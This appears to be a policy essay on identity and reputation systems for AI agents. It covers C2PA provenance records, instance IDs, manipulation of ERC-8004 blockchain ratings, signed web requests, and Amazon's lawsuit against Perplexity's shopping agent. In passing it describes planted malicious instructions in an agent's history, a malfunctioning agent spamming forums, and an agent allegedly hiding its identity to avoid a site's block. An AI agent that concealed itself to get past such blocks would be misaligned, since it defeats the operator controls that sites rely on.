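The C2PA standard allows custom assertions, so an operator could add an instance's ID as one. An attacker could copy the ID onto another picture but couldn't produce the operator's signature for that picture. This would protect against instance spoofing, but not completely. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, concluded that C2PA fails to meet its own security goals and is unreliable for high-stakes uses.

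Companies already mark AI output, but not with instance IDs. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words and a C2PA record on images and some other files. These marks indicate that Claude was probably or certainly involved, but do not identify a person, organisation or chat. The watermark has no room for such details, but the C2PA record could hold an instance ID with little extra engineering. Anthropic has not announced plans to add one.

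#### Names in content records

C2PA is relevant here because its designers tried to keep identity out of the standard. Its guiding principles, as presented by WITNESS, a human rights group involved in the work, say that the standard must not require the identity of anyone who makes a claim about a file. According to C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, the standard's own assertions cannot include explicit personal information as of version 2.0. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) describes this as shifting identity outside the core specifications. Other groups can still write extensions that attach a name.

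WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* describes a report the organisation launched in July 2026, which uses seven invented scenarios to explore the danger. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one about a documentary filmmaker. Her distributors require C2PA software, which prompts her for her name and email address during installation. By default, an identity extension then adds her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

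The report also considers forced disclosure. Without changing the standard, a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work may carry verified credentials. The standard's rules restrain the engineers who follow them, but they don't stop a legislature from requiring what the standard leaves optional. C2PA accepts in its harms assessment that states might misuse the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches".

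Records without names can still identify someone. The location and time attached to one photograph may be harmless, but the same data from months of photographs could show where an activist photographer goes. Checking a record can also create a new one, because some software does the check through an outside server that logs who asked about which file. Agent IDs could also create such logs. If shops had to look up IDs on a central server, its owner would learn which shops each agent visited.

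WITNESS nevertheless supports provenance records, which can help prove that footage of an abuse is real. In comments on the EU's rules, WITNESS (2026) asked that any necessary user data be kept to a minimum and not centralised. These requests are sensible, and operators could apply them to agent IDs by keeping users' names in their own files and out of the ID.

### The risks that Chan and colleagues foresaw

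Chan and colleagues directly predict function creep in their own 2024 proposal, writing that the existence of IDs "may engender pressure to attach additional information". For example, if services noticed that agents that abuse them tend to be active at certain hours or make certain requests, they would have a good reason to collect those patterns for all agents. The patterns would make individual users easier to identify.

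Services could also use the added information to rank users. If a characteristic is correlated with fraud, operators may want to include it in the ID, and honest people who share it could lose access. Chan and colleagues compare this to programs for detecting abusive language, which can be biased against African American English. They add that a ranking could be unjust even if the characteristic did cause fraud. American car insurers already do something similar when they charge good drivers more for having poor credit.

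Another risk is that services could track users by recording which IDs they have seen, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. An ID that lasts for one shoe purchase would reveal little, but a personal assistant that runs for a year under the same ID could reveal most of its user's preferences. Advertisers and political campaigns might then try to influence the assistant in order to reach the user.

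Pairwise pseudonyms would make such tracking harder, but they would weaken one of the main reasons for having IDs. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites. Its operator notices because several services report the same ID. If each service saw a different identifier, only the operator could connect the reports, and the services couldn't warn one another.

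Operators may keep a database that matches IDs with user accounts, which would let them connect an ID to a person even if nobody else could. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal this database and that "overreaching governments" could force operators to reveal who is behind an agent. The scam investigation relies on the same kind of record, so an operator that deleted it quickly would protect scammers as well as dissidents.

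#### Agents without an ID

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They doubt that a universal requirement is justified. They say that agents without IDs should still have access to services, though a service might limit how many requests these agents can make.

The size of that limit matters a lot. Suppose a shop lets agents with an ID open 100 pages an hour and agents without one open five. An agent comparing 60 pairs of shoes, one per page, would finish within an hour with an ID but need 12 hours without one, even though the shop could truthfully say it was open to both kinds of agent.

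Chan and colleagues also write that agents with IDs may come to deal mostly with one another, leaving agents without IDs at a severe disadvantage, so users "may have no choice" but to accept the risks. People who run agents on their own computers would be especially exposed because they have no operator to issue an ID. For them, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

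They also use website security as an example of how IDs might spread. The encrypted protocol HTTPS became the norm without a central authority requiring it, after browsers began to warn visitors about sites that lacked it. A similar change may be coming for media files. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines platforms giving priority to files with a verified origin. C2PA, however, says that people can have legitimate reasons for not using its records and that nobody should dismiss their work for it. HTTPS was a clear gain for the public, and a site's certificate reveals nothing about its visitors. An agent's ID could reveal a good deal about its user, so the same gradual pressure would do more harm.

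### Does an ID require inspecting the agent?

One critic of the proposal argues that it would create a powerful surveillance system. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its knowledge and its task, so whoever certifies that it is safe must examine all three. A personal agent's knowledge would include everything the user had told it, such as their illnesses, their travel plans and whom they are dating. The critic expects governments to want to control certification, and notes that most people don't live in liberal democracies.

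The critic would therefore require full IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. A personal agent would show a user ID and perhaps its model version, and the authorities would need a court order to obtain anything more.

This objection wrongly assumes that the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues requires a safety check for every ID. In the version they work out, the operator generates an identifier when a user opens a new chat, and certification is an optional attribute. In their certification scenario, a trusted third party reads an agent's history to check that nobody has planted malicious instructions in it, then adds a certificate to the ID. They warn that the third party would see the whole history, and suggest that it might test the agent's behaviour instead.

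The objection is stronger as a prediction. If banks refused agents without a certificate, and certifiers insisted on reading an agent's history, users would have to allow it even though the proposal never required it. The critic is also right that a company's agent and a private person's agent deserve different treatment, since a company can more easily afford an inspection and has less private information to lose.

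The critic's alternative also has weaknesses. Services could match their records more easily with a permanent user ID than with an instance ID, which changes every session. An agent that a self-employed person uses for both personal and business tasks would be hard to classify. And the agent in the telephone scam might well be a personal one, so the police would still need some way to find its user. The most useful part of the plan is that it would require a court order, whereas the 2024 paper mentions only that the police would "potentially" obtain a warrant for the operators' logs.

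### From instance IDs to legal identities

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines IDs with other tools, including identity binding. When an agent contacts a service, its ID could present a verified link to a person or company, along with any certificates.

The main argument for binding is that people would trust agents more if they could get redress from someone. Binding would also make Sybil attacks harder. The paper cites the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to play them. He would have had far more trouble creating the accounts if each had needed a verified person behind it.

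Binding doesn't have to make the user's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the ID could show only that a real person is responsible for the agent. Chan, Wei and their co-authors warn that somebody still has to collect the information, and that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas. They conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents and that it needs "proportionate confidentiality provisions". They leave open who could ask the intermediary for a name, and on what grounds. Eurodac's history suggests that these rules deserve the closest attention, because the EU gave the police access to fingerprints it had first collected for asylum cases.

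The 2025 paper is also more sceptical about certificates. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them, and a study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. Users who let a certifier read their agent's history might therefore give up their privacy and get little safety in return.

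Other organisations have since recommended IDs, and some have gone further than the original proposal. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) wrote *Identity Management for Agentic AI* for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls persistent IDs for individual instances a "foundational" control, because they let investigators tell apart the actions of otherwise identical agents. It also describes linking agents to their principals as part of identity management, whereas in 2024 attaching the user's identity was an option for high-stakes cases. This change in what experts recommend isn't function creep, because it doesn't alter the purpose of any system already in use.

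A poor design could be hard to replace once many services depend on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. The protocol lets any network claim to know the route to any other. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. A more secure version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

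The paper leaves open whether agent IDs will also need a registry or a system for reviewing agents. It warns that a company could favour its own agents by making its reputation system incompatible with its competitors' systems, so that agents couldn't transfer their reputations, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google. A shared system would prevent this and let a good agent take its reputation anywhere, but an agent with an undeserved bad rating could no longer escape it by switching platforms.

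## ERC-8004: a public ledger of agent ratings

ERC-8004 is a shared reputation system of this kind, a standard for listing AI agents and publishing ratings of them on blockchains such as Ethereum. Staff at MetaMask (which makes cryptocurrency wallets), the Ethereum Foundation and Google proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on January 29, 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. Anyone can read the ratings, nobody can delete them, and the standard sets no limits on what readers may do with them. Developers have begun to build rankings and filters on the ratings. No lender or insurer is known to have used them, so their spread to lending and insurance decisions is still a prediction.

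### The three registries

A blockchain is a record that thousands of computers each keep a copy of. Anyone can add an entry by paying a small fee, and because the computers compare their copies, nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. People add entries from an address, a string of characters that works like an account number. Creating an address is free and doesn't require a name. A blockchain can also hold programs, called smart contracts, that run on request and can read one another's data.

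ERC-8004 defines three such contracts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and an ownership token, which points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where it accepts work. An owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings go with it. According to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, which documents a copy of the contracts on another blockchain, the contract then erases the agent's payment address, so the buyer has to prove control of a new one.

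The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. The Validation Registry is for independent checks, in which someone reruns a job or supplies a cryptographic proof that the agent did it properly. The designers wanted the strength of the check to match the stakes, from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a disease. But the Validation Registry was not yet running on any of the three main blockchains in May 2026, so for now even a diagnosis would have to rely on ratings. Chain.Love describes the registry's specification as still under discussion.

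### From a finished job to a permanent record

Suppose a shoe shop pays an agent five dollars to translate its product descriptions into French. ERC-8004 doesn't handle payments, so the money moves separately. The rating then goes through these steps:

1. The shop's software sends the Reputation Registry the agent's number and a rating of 80. It can add two tags, such as "starred" for a quality score out of 100, and a link to a file with comments or proof of payment.
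2. The contract checks that the rating doesn't come from the agent's owner or from anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent. It doesn't check that the shop ever hired the agent.
3. The contract stores the rating and tags. It also writes a public log entry that includes the shop's address and the link.
4. Websites that follow the log copy the rating into their own listings.
5. If the shop changes its mind, it can revoke the rating. The contract marks the rating as revoked and leaves it out of averages, but anyone can still read it. Anyone can also attach a reply, for instance to show that the agent gave a refund.

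Real ratings can be much less informative than this one. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 80 that an agent on Ethereum received the day after launch. The comment, "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry," seems to praise ERC-8004 and doesn't mention any job. Six days later, an agent on another blockchain, Base, got a perfect 100 with a similar comment. Quicknode marks the linked file as not matching the digital fingerprint on record.

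The original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had clients publish ratings in their own files, and the blockchain recorded only that the agent had allowed a client to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site put the scores permanently on the blockchain so that any smart contract could read them.

| | Draft of August 2025 | Later draft | In use since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
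| Where the rating is | A file the client publishes | The blockchain | The blockchain |
| Form of the rating | An optional whole number | 0 to 100 | Almost any number, including negative ones |
| Who may rate | Clients the agent has authorised | Clients the agent has authorised | Anyone except the owner and the owner's delegates |

Under the original plan, the shop could have taken its file down, although others might have copied it first. Clients no longer need an agent's permission to rate it, so the agent cannot silence them by withholding permission, but people who have never dealt with the agent can now rate it too.

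### What the ratings are worth

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch until May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

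#### Ratings without evidence of a job

The researchers opened the files linked to the ratings and looked for a payment record or a reference to a task. They found neither for 98.7 percent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base, and practically all on BNB Smart Chain.

A client can hire an agent without attaching a receipt, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment used by x402, a common payment system for agents. Only 6.2 percent had. Some of the others may have used free services or paid from a different address, so their reviews aren't necessarily fake, but a reader can't tell which ones are real.

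#### Removing the suspect reviewers

A new address needs money for fees before it can rate anyone, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil attacks by tracing each reviewer's first funds back to their source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, deleted those reviewers' ratings, and counted how many agents had any ratings left.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
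| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The last row covers only agents that started with at least one rating. On Base, for example, 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents lost all their ratings.

A shared source of funds is grounds for suspicion but not proof. A company might fund its employees' addresses, and strangers who use the same cryptocurrency exchange might receive their first coins from the same address. The behaviour of the largest groups is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, after which all but one of the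 addresses became inactive.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspect ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think that much of this activity is automated seeding of the registry. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis, also found that agents rarely rate one another.

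#### The price of a good score

Most agents have so few ratings that changing their average is easy. Suppose clients trust only agents with an average of at least 90, and ratings can't exceed 100. The number of perfect ratings that an owner has to add is

k = n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

where n is the number of existing ratings and m is their average. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more. On Base, where the median fee for a rating was $0.0027, they would cost about one cent. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one extra rating, at a cost of $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum.

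The contract doesn't restrict ratings to a 100-point scale, so a single extreme rating can do far more damage than one within that scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. Anyone who requests an average from the contract must list the reviewers to include, so they can leave out a saboteur, but only after noticing the problem.

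Honest ratings can also produce a meaningless average, because reviewers use the same field for different things. A "reachable" rating of 1 means the agent answered when someone contacted it. If an agent has this rating and a quality score of 80, its overall average is 40.5. Even under the tag "review", some people on Ethereum appear to score out of 5 and others out of 100. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains showed no correlation.

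The sums at stake are tiny so far. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. The researchers did not study whether anyone had lost money by trusting a manipulated score. A score also does not limit how much a client can lose, so Zhang and colleagues propose capping payments instead.

### Why reuse is easy

#### Anyone can read the ratings

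ERC-8004 has no equivalent of a credit bureau to ask readers for a permissible purpose. Quicknode sells the data per request, without signup, to anyone with a digital-dollar wallet, according to its *ERC-8004 Docs*. A reader who keeps a copy of the blockchain can look up the data without Quicknode and without leaving a trace.

The log also exposes the clients. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), a proposal to add privacy to the standard, describes a financial service that hires one agent to route its trades and another to assess risk. If the service rates them regularly, a competitor can work out which agents it uses, how often it uses them and how satisfied it is. A person who rated an agent that gives advice on debt would be exposed in the same way if anyone could connect their blockchain address with their name. A lender might then use the rating to learn about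 the person rather than the agent.

ACTA also warns that a powerful company could identify and pressure people who criticise its agents. This is a forecast, like the competitor example. As a remedy, ACTA proposes that reviewers prove cryptographically that they dealt with the agent, without revealing their addresses.

#### The records do not expire

A rating under ERC-8004 has no end date, whereas credit bureaus and Eurodac eventually delete old records. The pre-launch text on Ethereum's site presents it as a strength that the blockchain's links and fingerprints "cannot be deleted, ensuring audit trail integrity". The text has a section on security but none on privacy.

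The explanation for a rating is less durable than the score. Comments and receipts are usually stored in a separate file, which can disappear if its host shuts down. An agent's score of 20 could then remain permanently without the note explaining that the agent had been offline for a day.

#### Every reader can calculate a different score

The standard lets its users decide how to calculate an agent's overall score from its ratings. Quicknode's website, for instance, counts only ratings that are between 0 and 100, have not been revoked, and have tags from its own list. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to merge an agent's ratings from several blockchains, would also take into account how many ratings the agent has. An agent could earn up to 7,000 points for quality, but the formula would halve those points for an agent with one rating and count them in full for an agent with 1,024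 or more.

| Agent | Average rating | Number of ratings | Points under TAP, before bonuses and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 7,000 × 0.5 = 3,500 |
| B | 80 | 1,024 | 5,600 × 1 = 5,600 |

A website that sorts by average would rank agent A first, while one that uses TAP would rank agent B first. Both rankings are defensible, and TAP's is probably more sensible. But an owner who wants to know why clients have stopped using an agent may have to examine a dozen formulas, some of them secret, and correcting one website's score wouldn't change the others.

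#### Any contract can act on them

A lending program on a blockchain could read an agent's ratings and refuse it a loan in the same transaction, without asking anyone for access, whereas a bank has to sign up with a bureau to get credit reports. An article on the technology site HackerNoon predicts that borrowers with good reputations might get larger loans or need less collateral. It also explains that ratings can't replace collateral altogether, since an anonymous agent risks only its reputation, while a bank can lend without security because courts can make the borrower pay.

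Insurance has been part of the plan since the original draft, in which De Rossi and colleagues mentioned "insurance pools". SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a copy of the standard's guide, also lists insurers among those who may build on the data. The term function creep is therefore hard to apply to the registry itself. If an insurer charges low-rated agents more, it will be using the data as the designers invited it to. Congress likewise permitted credit checks in hiring from the start.

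Koops's definition fits the services built on top of the registry better. A catalogue might begin by sorting agents by rating, then hide those below 50, and later refuse to list them. Each step would look like an improvement to the search page, but together they would turn the rating from a guide for clients into a condition of doing business. The shop that gave the translation agent 80 would have contributed to this without intending to.

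### Reuse in 2026

Much of the reuse so far has been by websites that display, filter and rank agents, as the designers described. Two pieces of software go further, though neither is known to have refused anyone.

Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (April 2026) describes how a contract would sort agents into tiers using ERC-8004 ratings from a list of trusted reviewers. If a rating doesn't follow the required format, the contract may cap it, ignore it or move the agent into a tier called "COLD". An agent could therefore drop a tier because of a reviewer's formatting mistake.

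In March a developer called rnwy (2026) proposed code that blocks a job if the client's trust score is too low. The code was awaiting approval, and it may not use ERC-8004 ratings, since it can take scores from any source that uses the right format. The proposal is still notable because it would score the client as well as the agent for hire.

Promoters of the standard already describe it in terms of credit. *Mantle Unlocks Autonomous Economy with ERC-8004 Deployment*, a press release from the blockchain Mantle carried by AAP, said that an agent's "credit score" would now follow it across platforms. Christopher's (2026) article on ERC-8004 for the cryptocurrency outlet Bankless is headlined "AI's Social Credit Score". These slogans don't show that anyone lends based on the ratings.

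The findings of Xiong and colleagues would give a careful lender good reason to avoid ERC-8004 ratings. But employers adopted credit reports despite poor evidence, and ERC-8004 ratings are cheaper and easier to get.

### The case for a reputation nobody owns

The designers mainly argue that it would be worse for one company to own the ratings of AI agents. Ethernal, a blockchain software firm, says that in that case "that platform controls who gets hired". An agent with an ERC-8004 record can instead move to any marketplace that reads the registry. SATI's copy of the guide calls the ratings a "public good", which new companies can use to compete with established ones.

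Abuse is also easier to find in an open system than in a closed one such as GIFCT's database. Xiong and colleagues could expose thousands of suspicious ratings only because every rating was public. Customers of a private marketplace with the same problem might never find out.

These advantages don't guarantee that power over reputation will be widely shared. FICO doesn't own Americans' credit files, yet its formulas dominate lending. Something similar could happen to agents if most marketplaces adopted one popular ranking. Xiong and colleagues mention a service, Helixa, that already ignores the contract's average and calculates its own "Cred Score" for agents on Base. Rivals could build a different score from the same data, which limits Helixa's power, but that would do little to help an agent that scored badly on the dominant ranking.

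Chain.Love describes the registry's contracts as upgradeable, so whoever holds the upgrade key can change the rules for future ratings.

By making the ledger public, the designers gave up the ability to refuse anyone access to the ratings. A legislature could still forbid lenders to use agent ratings, as some American states did with employers and credit reports. But Equifax could count how many employers were still requesting reports after a ban. With a public ledger, a regulator would have to detect each lender's use of the ratings from its lending decisions.

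The August 2025 draft would have kept some of this control without handing the ratings to one company. Thousands of clients would each have held their own ratings and could have withdrawn them. The record would have been patchier, with files going missing, and smart contracts couldn't have read the scores directly. That seems acceptable for an agent that translates shoe descriptions, but a client might fairly want a record that no one can take down for an agent that manages other people's savings.

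Making the ratings more reliable could increase the loss of control. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task, and that the registry limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds or a verified identity. Both changes would make ratings harder to fake. The public would also learn more about who paid whom, unless the proofs hid the names. Lenders and insurers would have more reason to take an interest.

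For now, the owner of a badly rated agent can escape the ratings by registering it again under a new number for a small fee. The more owners do this, the less clients can trust any agent without a history. Honest newcomers would then have trouble finding work, and marketplaces would have a reason to ask for something harder to replace than a number, such as the verified name of the person behind the agent.

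## Agent identity as a condition of entry: websites, payments and government standards

A website can check the identity of every agent that arrives, whereas a rating on a public ledger such as ERC-8004 has an effect only if somebody looks it up. Engineers have designed ways for agents to prove who runs them, a card network has built such a check into online shopping, and government bodies are working on standards. Some consequences are documented. Amazon has blocked two companies' shopping agents and sued one of the companies. It is still a prediction that shops, banks or governments will turn identity checks into lasting records of how agents and their users behave.

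### Signed web requests

A browser identifies itself to each website with a line of text called a user-agent string. The string was meant to help sites send pages that the browser could display, but any program can send a false one. In the 1990s some sites sent their better pages only to Netscape's browser, whose string began with "Mozilla". Microsoft made Internet Explorer call itself Mozilla too so that it would get those pages, and the string stopped being a reliable way to identify a browser. Most browsers still call themselves Mozilla.

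Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that engineers at Cloudflare and other companies have been developing since 2025, adds a digital signature that is much harder to fake. If the shoe-buying agent used it, a visit to the shop would go like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
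2. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign the shop's web address and the times at which the signature was made and will expire. It also tells the shop where to find the public key.
3. The shop, or a security company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A copied signature fails at any other shop, and at this one after it expires.
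4. The shop applies its own rule for that operator. It can admit the agent, refuse it or ask for money. Cloudflare began testing such charges for AI crawlers in 2025, using a standard web response that means "Payment Required".

A valid signature proves only that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key. It doesn't show which customer sent the agent, or whether the agent will order the right item. One key can cover all of an operator's customers, which protects their privacy but also means that a shop that blocks the key blocks all of them. An operator could instead give each customer a separate key, and if a shop made this a condition of entry, it would have a permanent identifier for each person.

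A signature lets a site detect an agent that lies about its operator, but not one that sends no signature and looks like an ordinary browser. To catch those agents, a site has to guess from visitors' behavior, and it may wrongly block people who browse in unusual ways, such as with a screen reader. If most large operators begin to sign, sites will have less reason to tolerate automated visitors that don't. Somebody who runs an agent at home can create a key for free, but a site will have no rule for an operator it has never heard of, and the easiest default is to refuse the agent.

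### Names tied to web domains

A shop that receives an unfamiliar key needs to know whose it is. Two projects would use domain names that companies already own, such as example.com, to identify the key's owner.

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes an open specification that combines domain names, certificates and a public log of registrations. Its sample agent is called "v1.0.0.payments.example.com". Other agents can check that this name is bound to the domain, that the registration is current and that the sample agent holds the right key. Including the version number in the name could help with a problem in reputation scores, because a new version would not automatically inherit the old one's ratings. The specifications are still drafts, but developers can already run a working example.

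The other project, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name and backed by cryptographic proof. According to *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026), it comes from Innovation Labs, a division of the domain registry company Identity Digital, which has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body. In July 2026 Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, joined the project's advisory council. Identity Digital would presumably benefit if every company with an agent needed a domain name, although most companies already have one.

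Domain names suit companies better than individuals. A company can run thousands of customers' agents under one domain, and a shop would learn only the company's name. Someone who runs a personal agent would have to buy a domain, give a registrar their payment details and use the same name at every shop, so shops could match their records of that person.

Agent Name Service leaves decisions about access to others: "Applications still decide what a peer may do." However, it would give websites a stable name for each agent, which they could use to refuse it entry. Outsiders could also attach ratings to these names without the project's permission, much as ERC-8004 attaches ratings to agents' ID numbers.

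### Cards and commercial checks

In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, so a shop can distinguish an agent that Visa has approved from other automated visitors. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or buying, and send payment details and data that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

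Shops have a good reason to want signatures from shopping agents. They often block automated visitors to stop card fraud, and without a signature they could block a customer's agent by mistake. But recognising the customer goes further than recognising the agent. If shops came to expect customer data while an agent was still comparing prices, they could set the price according to who the customer was. The protocol would allow this, but that doesn't mean any shop does it.

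Approval by a card network could also become more powerful than approval by one shop. Banks use Mastercard's MATCH database to list businesses whose card processing they have ended for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Entries normally stay for five years, and a listed business struggles to find another bank to process its card payments. A network that approves agents could keep a similar list of agents or operators. An operator whose agents often ordered the wrong items might then lose access to every shop that relied on the network's approval.

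Identity companies have begun to offer checks on agents too. In 2025 Trulioo, which verifies people and businesses for banks, proposed a "Digital Agent Passport" with the payment company PayOS. The passport would combine a check on an agent's developer with evidence that the user had authorized the agent. Vouched, another identity company, opened a public directory of agents' reputations. The companies' contracts would determine whether Trulioo, PayOS and Vouched could sell this information to lenders or insurers, unless a law restricted it as the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts credit reports.

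### Amazon against Perplexity

The best-documented conflict over agents that don't identify themselves concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser runs on the user's computer, so its requests to Amazon come from there.

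Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter its store. It repeated this after the release and sued in November 2025. Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) that the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that the user had activated an agent. The string would have let Amazon block Comet's Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the Assistant's string after Amazon first blocked it.

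#### What the courts decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order about a week later and cancelled it on August 4.

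The appeal depended on the meaning of "access". The judges had to decide whether Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers at all before considering whether it had permission.

| | Amazon | Perplexity | The appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accessed Amazon's computers? | Perplexity, because its servers direct the Assistant | The user, because no Perplexity computer contacted Amazon's servers | The user, with the Assistant as a tool |
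| Is the Assistant like an ordinary browser? | No, because it acts autonomously and Safari only displays pages | Yes, because Safari also fills in addresses and payment details | It appears to do more than collect data passively, but it is not a person under the law |
| Is it a security risk? | Yes, and several researchers confirmed this | Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the risks, and Perplexity has addressed any that existed | Amazon's evidence was limited |

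The judges had little guidance from earlier cases. In 2016 the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges in that case assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022 a lower court found no violation by a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users. Comet does not closely resemble either Power's service or the extension.

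Smith also pointed out that if Perplexity had broken a criminal law by accessing Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might have helped commit the crime. The judges doubted that Congress had intended this. They limited their decision to the facts of the case and did not decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes under other laws.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court.

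#### Security or competition

Amazon has a real security argument. An agent working in a customer's account can see private information, and Comet sends screenshots of what it sees to another company. A shop that knew an agent was present could ask the customer to confirm an expensive order, or investigate more easily if the agent bought the wrong thing. But Amazon's evidence was weaker than its argument, because only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website other than Amazon, and none involved Amazon itself.

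Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. It would also have a commercial reason to object even to a perfectly secure agent, because software that goes straight to the requested product skips advertisements.

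Amazon's refusal to admit Perplexity's agent before Comet came out suggests that its later demand for identification was at least partly about controlling which companies may bring customers to its store. If the agent had identified itself, Amazon could have enforced that refusal more easily. This doesn't prove that Amazon's security concerns were insincere, and the appeals court made no finding about its motives.

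On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

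Amazon's best reply is that a business may choose its partners for commercial reasons. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. The comparison is partly fair, because a restaurant has to deal with complaints about a delivery it didn't arrange, but a Comet user is already Amazon's customer and is using their own account. If large shops refuse every agent except their own, customers lose the chance to have an independent agent compare prices.

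#### From hacking law to terms of service

The August ruling did not require Amazon to admit agents. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Amazon has since shown people who sent Muse to its store a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". On September 21 Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the facts about Perplexity's own servers. Because the judges had limited their decision to the existing record, new facts about those servers could matter.

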